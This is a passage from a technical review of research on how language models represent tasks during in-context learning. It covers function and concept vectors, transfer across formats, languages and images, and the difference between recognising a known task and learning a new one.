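The instruction heads have a larger effect with demonstrations (0.0029) than the demonstration heads have with instructions (0.0018). But the top heads for demonstrations also have much larger effects than the top heads for instructions. Relative to the top heads in each setting, the instruction heads have about 21% of the effect with demonstrations, while the demonstration heads have about 50% with instructions. This adjustment also reverses the comparison in the three other models with reported scores. The head scores are therefore weak support for the explanation, although the accuracies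 of the mixed vectors still show an asymmetry.

### Do the two vectors carry different information?

If demonstrations and instructions produced the same vector, adding both vectors should provide no more information than adding one. In three of the four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, adding both gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. But adding one of the vectors twice sometimes did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. It is unclear how much comes from different information in the two vectors.

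In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models trained to follow instructions and added them to the base models without that training. Accuracy rose substantially in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in some cases almost to the level of the trained model. The Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. At least some base models can therefore use a task representation that they don't readily form from an instruction themselves.

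Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation. Their method would miss a head that represents the task the same way for every presentation but has little effect on the answer when patched alone.

### How to find heads that respond to the relation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, searched for such heads directly. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, category ("apple" to "fruit") and effect ("rain" to "wet"). They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They built 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of relation and format. The models tested were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

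They chose the heads with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For one attention head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal, or at right angles.
3. Mark each pair with a 1 if both prompts show the same relation, whatever their formats, and with a 0 otherwise.
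4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks. It is high if pairs with the same relation tend to have the most similar outputs.

Suppose there are only four prompts, which show antonyms and plurals, each as an open-ended (OE) and a multiple-choice (MC) question. Two invented heads might give these similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
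| Antonym OE, antonym MC | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Plural OE, plural MC | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym OE, plural OE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Antonym MC, plural MC | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Antonym OE, plural MC | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Antonym MC, plural OE | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Head A responds mainly to the relation and gets a rank correlation of 0.83, the highest possible here if no two similarities are equal. Head B responds mainly to the format and gets 0, even though it distinguishes the relations within each format.

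Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores and called the result a concept vector. For comparison, they built function vectors from the heads with the largest average effects in activation patching across all three formats.

### Function vectors group by format

The top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top 20 shared at most four heads. The two properties are somewhat related, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Both kinds of head also tend to be in similar layers.

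Function vectors for the same relation were also nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, though the type of question still had a slight effect.

Multiple-choice answers were letters, which could have separated the function vectors for these prompts from the others. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also had the model write out the chosen word. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group, so the difference between letters and words can't explain the result.

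The grouping of concept vectors by relation is weaker evidence because Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads for that property. A more independent test is whether the vectors change the model's answers in the same way.

### Steering the answer for "salty"

For this test, they wrote ambiguous prompts that began with three examples of one relation, followed by two translations from English to French and a query. The model tended to continue with French. For the query "salty" after antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of a French translation a probability of 49%, and "sweet" only 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added an antonym vector from each of the three formats. The largest increases in probability, in percentage points, were:

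| Vector comes from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts kept the relation. "Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for the opposite of salty. The vector seems to carry both the relation and an instruction to answer in another language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly promotes the bracket before each answer's letter, which is useless here.

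The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases, but it doesn't seem to encode "English antonym". In a second experiment, the ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English, and concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. The vector apparently supplied the antonym relation, while the rest of the prompt determined the language.

However, concept vectors had smaller effects overall and did little in zero-shot prompts. Activation patching didn't identify the attention heads behind them as important. The ambiguous prompts contained three antonym pairs, so a concept vector could strengthen a task that was already active. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only modify one that is already present.

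They suggest that the heads in concept vectors may detect the relation and those in function vectors may apply it. Alternatively, the concept heads may form a backup mechanism that the model doesn't normally need. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. The concept vector therefore comes close to a representation of the task that doesn't depend on how the task is presented, but the evidence that the model relies on it is weak.

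The steering may also exaggerate how much format dominates function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues used between one and five heads and multiplied the resulting vectors by 10 or 15, whereas Todd and colleagues added the sum of ten or more heads without a multiplier. A large multiplier enlarges the part that promotes the bracket along with the part that represents the relation.

### Nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a task

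Opiełka and colleagues infer from the near-orthogonality that function vectors have no abstract task representation that is linearly accessible in every format. But a large format component could hide a smaller one that represents the relation. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $r$, and that the parts for different formats and relations are all orthogonal to one another. If every $f$ is three times as long as every $r$, the similarity between different relations in the same format is

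$$\frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2+|r|^2} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9$$

The similarity between the same relation in two different formats is

$$\frac{|r|^2}{|f|^2+|r|^2} = \frac{1}{9+1} = 0.1$$

These vectors are nearly orthogonal across formats even though their relation part is identical. The invented proportions also reproduce the reported similarity of 0.90 within one type of question. Researchers could look for a shared part by subtracting each format's average vector and comparing what remains.

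Opiełka and colleagues do have evidence that the heads carry something useful across formats. They recorded head outputs on working prompts in one format and patched them into prompts in another format whose examples no longer showed the relation, because unrelated words had replaced the inputs (for example, "House → Cold" instead of "Hot → Cold"). In Llama 3.1 70B, the best single head raised the average probability of the right answer as follows:

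| Outputs recorded on | Patched into English | Patched into French | Patched into multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.41 | | 0.01 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.23 | 0.12 | |

Head outputs recorded on multiple-choice prompts can therefore help substantially with open-ended questions, even though the vectors have low similarity. The most effective heads overlapped with those used to build the function vectors, but never with the top five used for the concept vectors. Some of the improvement may have come from overwriting misleading information from the mismatched examples, and patching in outputs recorded on a different relation would show how much.

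The effect in the opposite direction is tiny. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model must also compare the options and find the right letter, so restoring the relation in one head may not be enough.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports another set of heads common to different styles of prompting, whose outputs decode to words describing the task. Like concept-vector heads, they differ from function-vector heads. According to the paper, they influence how the model retrieves the answer, which would give them a more direct role than patching experiments have shown for concept vectors.

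### Transfer between languages

A single translation function vector works across many languages. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from English-French, English-German or English-Spanish word pairs. They added each vector to zero-shot prompts in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then checked how highly the model ranked the correct translation in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

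Correct translations rose in rank in all ten languages. For "password" in Gemma-2-2B, the tokens that gained most included words in Italian, French, Spanish and Russian. Of the top ten heads for each target language, 8 were shared across languages in Gemma-2-2B, 7 in Llama 3.2 3B and 6 in Tiny Aya. Removing the direction of a translation vector from the residual stream lowered the rank of correct translations, including in languages not used to extract the vector. Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most 1 or 2 percentage points.

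Laiyk and colleagues point out that moving the correct answer from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement in rank, although the model would still output something else.

The result also raises the question of what counts as part of the task. Translating from English to French includes producing the right language, so a vector that also promotes Italian and Russian words has captured "translate" but not the full task. Opiełka and colleagues saw something similar in their larger models, where function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as much as those from French prompts did. They treat this as interference from the format, because the task was to give an antonym in English. Laiyk and colleagues treat the same kind of generality as evidence of a shared translation signal. Both interpretations are reasonable, because the choice of language helps define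 a translation task but only affects how an antonym task is presented.

Emotion detection is a clearer case of one task in several languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from labelled sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. On English sentences, Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 score of 36.4 out of 100 without a vector, 53.7 with the English vector, 51.5 with the Chinese and 54.4 with the Spanish. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed labels and false alarms, and gives each emotion equal weight.

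The vectors from different languages were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers are hard to interpret without comparing them to vectors for other tasks in the same format. Much of the similarity could come from the format, since a shared question type was enough for an average similarity of 0.90 in experiments by Opiełka and colleagues.

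The vectors may also mainly convey the type of answer. Xue and colleagues made the task harder by listing irrelevant labels, such as colours and countries, alongside the emotions. Qwen3-8B's score on English sentences dropped to 0.6, and the Spanish vector raised it to 50.2. For one sentence expressing fear, the model answered "yellow" without a vector and "fear" with one. A vector that only made emotion words more likely could produce this change, because the model could then choose the right emotion from the sentence itself.

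### Transfer from text to images

The strongest evidence for a shared representation comes from models that process both text and images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) extracted task vectors from text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and inserted them into prompts where the query was an image, such as a country's flag. The six tasks were to give a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour.

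They followed Hendel and colleagues' procedure of replacing the state at the last token. With all combinations of text and images, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Text examples, text query | Text examples, image query | Image examples, image query | Image examples, text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | | |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Idefics2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

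LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples, so two of its cells are empty. With no examples or vector, accuracy on image queries was at most 1%. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would have scored 14%.

On image queries, task vectors from text worked better than those from images. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce noisier vectors because the model first has to recognize what each picture shows. In a t-SNE plot for Idefics2, the task vectors grouped mainly by task, while the states for the images and words themselves grouped by whether the input was an image or text.

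This sharing could come from language training. Idefics2 and LLaVA-v1.5 both started from pretrained language models, and task vectors from those language models also worked on image queries when inserted into Idefics2 and LLaVA-v1.5. In Idefics2, they reached 52% accuracy, compared with 51% for its own text vectors. But this explanation doesn't cover Mantis-Fuyu, whose underlying model learned from text and images together from the start.

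Luo and colleagues found that written instructions also produced usable vectors in Idefics2, which worked about as well as vectors from five text examples. Averaging the two kinds improved on the examples alone by 18%. The average can't be longer than both original vectors, so a stronger intervention alone can't explain this gain, as it might when Davidson and colleagues add two function vectors. The gain could still come from averaging out noise.

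The transfer between media doesn't show that the vectors contain rules. Each of the six tasks has its own type of answer, so a vector that only promoted colour words could help the model answer "orange" when shown a picture of a persimmon. A better test would use tasks that share the same possible answers, such as naming the next day and naming the previous day, and present the day as a picture.

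The fact that a vector from text examples works on an image query does not show that the model normally uses a shared representation. When Luo and colleagues put the text examples directly before an image query, Idefics2 scored 18%, compared with 51% when they inserted the vector. It often described the image or repeated part of the input instead of doing the task. The model evidently formed a vector that its later layers could apply to an image, but it did not reliably apply that vector on its own.

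### How much of the task stays the same?

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies change different things. Todd and colleagues' templates all present an input followed by a space for the output. Luo and colleagues change the medium of the input but keep the same question-and-answer markers, and every answer is still a word. In both studies, once the model has recognized the input, it can use the same steps to produce an answer, so a vector from one prompt can work in another.

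In a multiple-choice question, the model has to compare the listed options instead of recalling a word, even though the relation between the query and the right option is the same. A function vector comes from the last token, where the model prepares its next output, so it is likely to reflect how the model finds the answer as well as the relation. Opiełka and colleagues therefore propose that a function vector depends on both the relation and the format.

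When a prompt gives an instruction instead of examples, the query and answer stay the same, but the model has to identify the task from different information. Attention heads that extract the relation from example pairs have no pairs to use. The model could therefore need different heads to identify the task, even if it later represents the task in the same way. The small overlap in heads that Davidson and colleagues found is evidence against a single mechanism for inferring tasks, but weaker evidence against a shared task representation.

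## Do language models select among tasks they already know?

A prompt that pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan indicates that the task is to name a capital. It doesn't contain the answer, Tokyo, so the model must already know it. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this prompt to test for task recognition, in which a model identifies from the prompt a task it learned in training.

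Suppose one prompt labels enthusiastic film reviews "@" and hostile ones "#", and another prompt swaps the two symbols. The model can't have learned from training which symbol goes with which kind of review, so it has to learn this from the demonstrations. Learning a new mapping in this way is called task learning.

Most tasks in the studies of task vectors and function vectors resemble the capitals prompt. The pair "hot → cold" doesn't contain the antonym of any other word, and a list of English words with their French translations doesn't contain the translation of a new one. A vector that restores performance on these tasks may therefore only select one of many tasks the model already knows, though the model would still be inferring a latent task.

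### When wrong labels hardly matter

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from prompts with random labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model with a direct method, which picks the label that is most probable given the text, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable.

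Min and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations in each prompt. When they replaced every label with a random one from the same dataset, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all combinations of model and method. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

With only two labels, a random label is right half the time, so these prompts still contained some correct information. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J kept 97% of its improvement from demonstrations. On classification tasks, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

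Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Demonstrations that contained only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. The models apparently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the answer format, then relied on their training to match texts with answers.

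Some of the small losses are weaker evidence than they seem. With the direct method, GPT-J and two other models were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly make them worse. Min and colleagues therefore give these results less weight. The averages also hide larger losses, such as GPT-J's drop of nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset.

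The finding also doesn't extend to the word tasks in the vector studies. When Todd and colleagues shuffled the outputs, GPT-J missed about 60% of the answers it otherwise got right. The labels "positive" and "negative" are almost enough to identify the task, but a shuffled list of adjectives could come from antonyms, synonyms or many other relations.

### Labels without a meaning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognition from learning by changing the labels in three ways:

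1. Gold prompts have the correct labels, so a model can use both abilities.
2. Random prompts have labels drawn at random from the dataset's own set, which leaves only recognition.
3. Abstract prompts replace the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and remove any wording that describes the task. Each prompt has its own random assignment of symbols to classes, so the model has to learn the assignment from the pairs.

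They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. When the demonstrations had random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight demonstrations.

Accuracy with abstract labels depended strongly on model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models gained almost nothing from more demonstrations, but the largest models improved steadily, and with 32 demonstrations they did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. On a dataset of hateful tweets, for example, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 55% with eight demonstrations to 64% with 32. With random labels, it stayed at 56–57%.

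Recognition may still improve with model size even though performance with random labels stays flat. Larger models rely more on how inputs and labels are paired, so random labels should lower their performance more, which could hide an improvement in recognition.

Pan and colleagues also define recognition more narrowly than the everyday sense of the word. In their formal definition, a model that only recognizes the task ignores the pairing altogether:

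$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The right side contains the demonstrated inputs and outputs as two separate collections. But a model may need the pairs to choose between tasks it already knows. For example, "next day" and "previous day" have the same inputs and outputs but pair them differently. Function-vector heads restore information that shuffling destroys, so they go beyond recognition in this narrow sense. They may still only help the model select a familiar task.

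Even with abstract labels, a model can rely heavily on recognizing a task it already knows. To label reviews "@" and "#", it has to identify sentiment, a concept it knows from training, as the relevant feature, and then work out which symbol stands for which sentiment. With two classes there are only two possible assignments, so the prompt has to supply just one bit of new information about the labels, while with three classes there are six possible assignments. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the demonstrated patterns back to concepts from training, which they say could be considered an advanced form of task recognition.

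Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Newer tests of learning

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tried to make recognition harder by changing the inputs instead of the labels. They replaced some words with unrelated ones, using two kinds of cipher. In a reversible cipher, each word always has the same replacement, so "school" might always become "apple". In an irreversible cipher, "school" gets a new random replacement each time it appears. Both disguise the text, but only the reversible cipher has a pattern to learn, so the difference in accuracy between the two measures learning.

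With 20 demonstrations, the reversible cipher changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points, compared with the irreversible one:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| Choosing how a text continues | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
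| Finding what a pronoun refers to | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

On the Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B's advantage rose to 10.1 points with 50 demonstrations. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate under both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers was no larger.

These gains are good evidence that models learn something from the prompt that training could not have supplied, but they don't show that the models decipher the text. If "today" always replaces "love", "today" appears mostly in positive reviews, and a model can learn that association directly. Fang and colleagues also chose demonstrations that shared replaced words with the query, which would help a model that only matched the query to similar examples.

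Another test flips the labels, so that the model has to call positive texts "negative" and vice versa. A model that only recognized the task would get nearly every answer wrong. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the flipped label in about 52% of cases on two datasets of film reviews, which is close to chance. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. Small size alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning flipped labels.

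*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for recognising tasks and for learning them in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Its recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies in the directions of the possible labels. Its learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label over the others, relative to the head's recognition score. In Llama 3 8B, the two sets of heads scoring in the top 3% overlapped little. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads.

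A recognition head in this sense promotes the set of possible answers, which a vector without a rule would also do. The learning score is also hard to interpret by itself, because a head that promotes "positive" for an enthusiastic review may rely on what the model learned in training. Yang, Cho and Inoue report further support from experiments in which they altered the demonstrations or disabled the heads.

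Learning an unfamiliar system from a prompt is much harder than learning new names for familiar classes. Lepori and colleagues had models infer a hidden grid of words and found that even the best closed reasoning models they tested could not reliably use such novel patterns. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 realistic tasks that depend on new knowledge in the prompt. The best model in its original evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, and the tasks involve far more than mapping inputs to outputs, so the score is weak evidence of whether current models can learn a simple mapping.

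### Several tasks in one prompt

If a model selects among known tasks, a prompt with examples of several tasks should make it divide its probability among them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* with GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. In one experiment, the prompts contained sums with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, with 20 examples of each kind in random order.

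For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the answer in numerals a probability of 0.52, and the same answer in the three languages 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. If the model had matched the proportions in the prompt, each of the four versions would have received 0.25.

In all four sets of tasks tested, every model typically gave a noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks, but some tasks' answers got much more than others. When the prompt mixed naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalizing its name, GPT-3.5 gave the capital by far the highest probability. When it mixed giving the first letter with giving the last, all three models gave the last letter almost no probability.

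The latent-variable formula predicts that a model uncertain about the task will divide probability between tasks. But the same division could arise if each demonstration added to the probability of its own kind of answer, without the model inferring which task is correct. The two explanations predict different results when one task has more examples than another.

Xiong and colleagues tested such uneven prompts with Qwen-1.5 models. The prompts contained 60 examples of six operations on a number, such as doubling it or squaring it. In one version, half of the examples added one, and the other five operations each made up a tenth of the examples. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave probabilities close to these proportions.

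A model that believed the whole prompt showed a single task should have behaved very differently. Suppose that each example is only twice as probable under its own task as under another. With 30 examples of adding one and 6 of doubling, the odds in favour of adding one would be

$$\frac{2^{30}}{2^{6}} = 2^{24} \approx 17 \text{ million to } 1$$

if the two tasks were equally likely at the start. The model should have given almost all its probability to adding one. Its actual output looks much more like a count of the examples.

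This doesn't rule out belief altogether. Ordinary text contains plenty of mixed lists, so the model might have inferred that the prompt was a mixture and estimated the proportions. But Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each contained a single task. When they later gave it mixtures of two tasks, its probabilities roughly followed the proportions, even though its training had included no mixed prompts and so gave it no reason to infer a mixture.

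### Mixtures of task vectors

Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B on prompts that mixed tasks, and projected them onto two axes chosen to separate the individual tasks. Vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two tasks' vectors, and vectors from equal mixtures of three tasks lay near the middle of the three tasks' vectors.

They then built mixtures directly from the vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$ for two tasks:

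$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_A + (1-\lambda)v_B$$

Inserting the weighted average $v_\lambda$ into a prompt without demonstrations gave both tasks' answers some probability, and changing $\lambda$ shifted the balance between them. But compared with a real mixed prompt, irrelevant answers got more probability and the balance followed $\lambda$ less closely. Averaging vectors is therefore enough to make the model give probability to both tasks' answers, but it doesn't fully explain what the model does with mixed demonstrations.

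The vector for a mixture of tasks would lie between the vectors for single tasks whether the model holds a belief about which task applies or blends the tasks. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require a belief. If each demonstration contributes roughly independently to a function vector, a prompt that mixes tasks will produce a mixed vector.

Prompts with ambiguous but not contradictory examples give better evidence of belief. In Bakalova and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2 2B usually gave the right past tense even though most of the examples could also be read as copying. Varying the proportions of ambiguous, clear and contradictory examples in prompts to the same model could show when it weighs the evidence from each example and when it only counts examples.

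Fitting a formula for belief to a model's answers can't by itself show whether the model selects among tasks it already knows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses such a formula to predict how often a language model will adopt flipped sentiment labels. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, across different numbers of demonstrations and strengths of steering. But a model could produce the same curve by adding up contributions from the demonstrations.

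### Does a clearer task representation make a better answer?

In *Emergence of Abstractions* (later renamed *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*), Han, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how clearly models separate tasks internally. They used two groups of six tasks, and the inputs within each group looked alike. In one group, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR.

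Their measure, task decodability, works as follows:

1. Collect the hidden state just before the answer from 100 prompts for each task.
2. Take one state and find the 10 others that are closest to it.
3. Guess its task by a majority vote of those 10.
4. Repeat this for every state and record the share of correct guesses.

Llama 3.1 8B was generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. States for AND, OR, nouns and pronouns formed clear groups. States for XOR, XNOR, adjectives and prepositions overlapped with states from prompts whose answers followed no rule, and the model usually did poorly on these four tasks. The relationship between decodability and accuracy also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and three Gemma-2 models.

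The poor results on XOR are unlikely to come from a lack of evidence in the prompt. The results for the four possible pairs of digits fully specify a logical operation. Four demonstrations contain 20 such pairs, and the chance that a particular one never appears is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Nearly 99% of prompts therefore specify the whole operation. Han, Song and colleagues suggest that models recognize AND and OR more easily because these are more common in language. But XOR may also be harder to compute, and they did not measure how often each operation appeared in training.

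Two kinds of intervention test whether a clearer representation causes better answers. The first is patching. Inserting the average state from prompts where the model had inferred the task correctly raised accuracy by up to about 14% on well-separated tasks. Inserting the average state from prompts with no rule reduced it by up to about 15%. On poorly separated tasks, the changes were only about 2% and 6%. These results show that the states influence the answers, but not that the separation between them makes the answers better.

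The second intervention was to train parts of Llama 3.1 8B further on the tasks. The table also includes a version in which the prompt named the task:

| Version | Decodability, parts of speech | Accuracy | Decodability, binary operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
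| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the first 10 layers made the tasks easier to separate and improved accuracy far more than training the last 10. Han, Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the early layers encode the task and the later ones carry it out. But training the early layers may also have improved other abilities, including how the model processes sentences and binary numbers.

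In the rest of the table, decodability does not reliably predict accuracy once researchers change the model or the prompt. Training the last 10 layers raised accuracy on binary operations from 26.2% to 66.3%. Decodability had to stay at 0.43, because the researchers measured it in a layer before the trained ones. So either the model contained more usable information than the nearest-neighbour vote detected, or its later layers learned to get that information from the demonstrations.

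Naming the task had the opposite result on parts of speech. Decodability rose to 0.97, slightly higher than after training the first 10 layers, but accuracy was only half as high as after that training. Han, Song and colleagues caution that decodability may have reflected the words that named the task. On binary operations, decodability was already high in the earliest layers, before the model could have inferred much. Their results are good evidence that identifying the task and carrying it out can each limit performance, but weaker evidence that decodability measures how well the model identifies the task.

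### What the unknown training tasks leave open

Experiments on pretrained models can show whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and outputs, and whether it can follow a mapping that is almost certainly new to it, such as a random assignment of symbols or a reversible cipher. Experiments with such mappings rule out the idea that a model can only look up complete input-output mappings from training.

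They can't show how much of a new mapping the model assembles from familiar parts. A model that labels positive reviews "@" might have learned a new task, or it might have recognized sentiment classification and substituted the new symbols for the usual labels. Whether these two explanations differ depends on what counts as one task. Even when the training text is public, as it is for OLMo, nobody has a list of the tasks it contains.

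The latent-variable account is difficult to refute with pretrained models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that the account assumes the target task already has some probability under the mixture of training tasks. If a model succeeds on an unusual task, a defender can say that training gave the task some probability, and if the model fails, that the probability was too low. To test the assumption, researchers need to choose which tasks go into the training data and then give the model one they left out.

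## What do small transformers trained on known tasks represent?

When researchers train a small transformer on data they generate themselves, they know every task it has seen. They can calculate how probable each task is given the prompt, compare the model's answer with the ideal Bayesian one, and test the model on a task they left out of training.

Suppose that a model has only ever seen flips of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time. It now sees 14 heads in 20 flips. If both coins were equally likely at the start, the probability of the fair coin is now about 0.81, and the model should predict heads with a probability of

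$$0.19 \times 0.9 + 0.81 \times 0.5 \approx 0.58$$

After 14 heads in 20 flips, a model that counts would predict heads with probability $14/20 = 0.70$. After 140 heads in 200 flips, a model that retrieves a known coin assigns almost all its probability to the fair coin and predicts 0.50, while the counting model still predicts 0.70. If the flips come from a third coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the retrieving model's predictions get worse with more flips. Because the two strategies give different predictions, an experimenter can check which one better matches the trained model's predictions.

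### Theories of retrieval and generalization

Xie and colleagues developed a formal theory of retrieval. In their setting, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. A latent concept, fixed within each document, determines how the process moves. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept.

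A prompt with demonstrations differs from these documents because it joins short, independent examples with separators. Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor still approaches the best possible answers as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in training. The evidence each example gives for the right concept must also outweigh the error introduced by the unnatural jumps between examples. The theorem covers any system that predicts the training text this well, so it doesn't show how a transformer stores the concept. In their experiments, LSTMs, an older type of network, also learned in context.

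Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens outside the training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each of their tasks is a list of weights $w$, and the output for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$ plus noise. The two strategies correspond to different estimates of the weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{retrieve}} = \sum_k p(w_k \mid S)\, w_k, \qquad \hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

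The retrieval estimate averages the training tasks $w_k$ according to their probability given the demonstrations $S$. The other estimate, ridge regression, allows any list of weights and fits one to the demonstrations. In its formula, the rows of $X$ are the demonstrated inputs, $y$ contains the outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the retrieval estimate and failed on new tasks. Above a threshold number of tasks, they behaved much like ridge regression and could solve new tasks. The title calls this "non-Bayesian" because retrieval is still the ideal strategy for a finite list of training tasks, so a model that generalizes is slightly less accurate on them.

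### When a task vector forms

These results concern the models' answers, which a network could produce without a vector for the task. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for such a vector in transformers they trained from scratch. Their prompts begin with a placeholder token, followed by alternating inputs and outputs. They saved the state at a demonstrated output and inserted it at the placeholder of a prompt that contained only a new input. The saved state comes before any query, so this version of Hendel and colleagues' procedure doesn't need a dummy query.

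On linear regression with six weights, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25 with the vector, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. It did somewhat better with the demonstrations themselves. The vector worked best when taken from the second layer.

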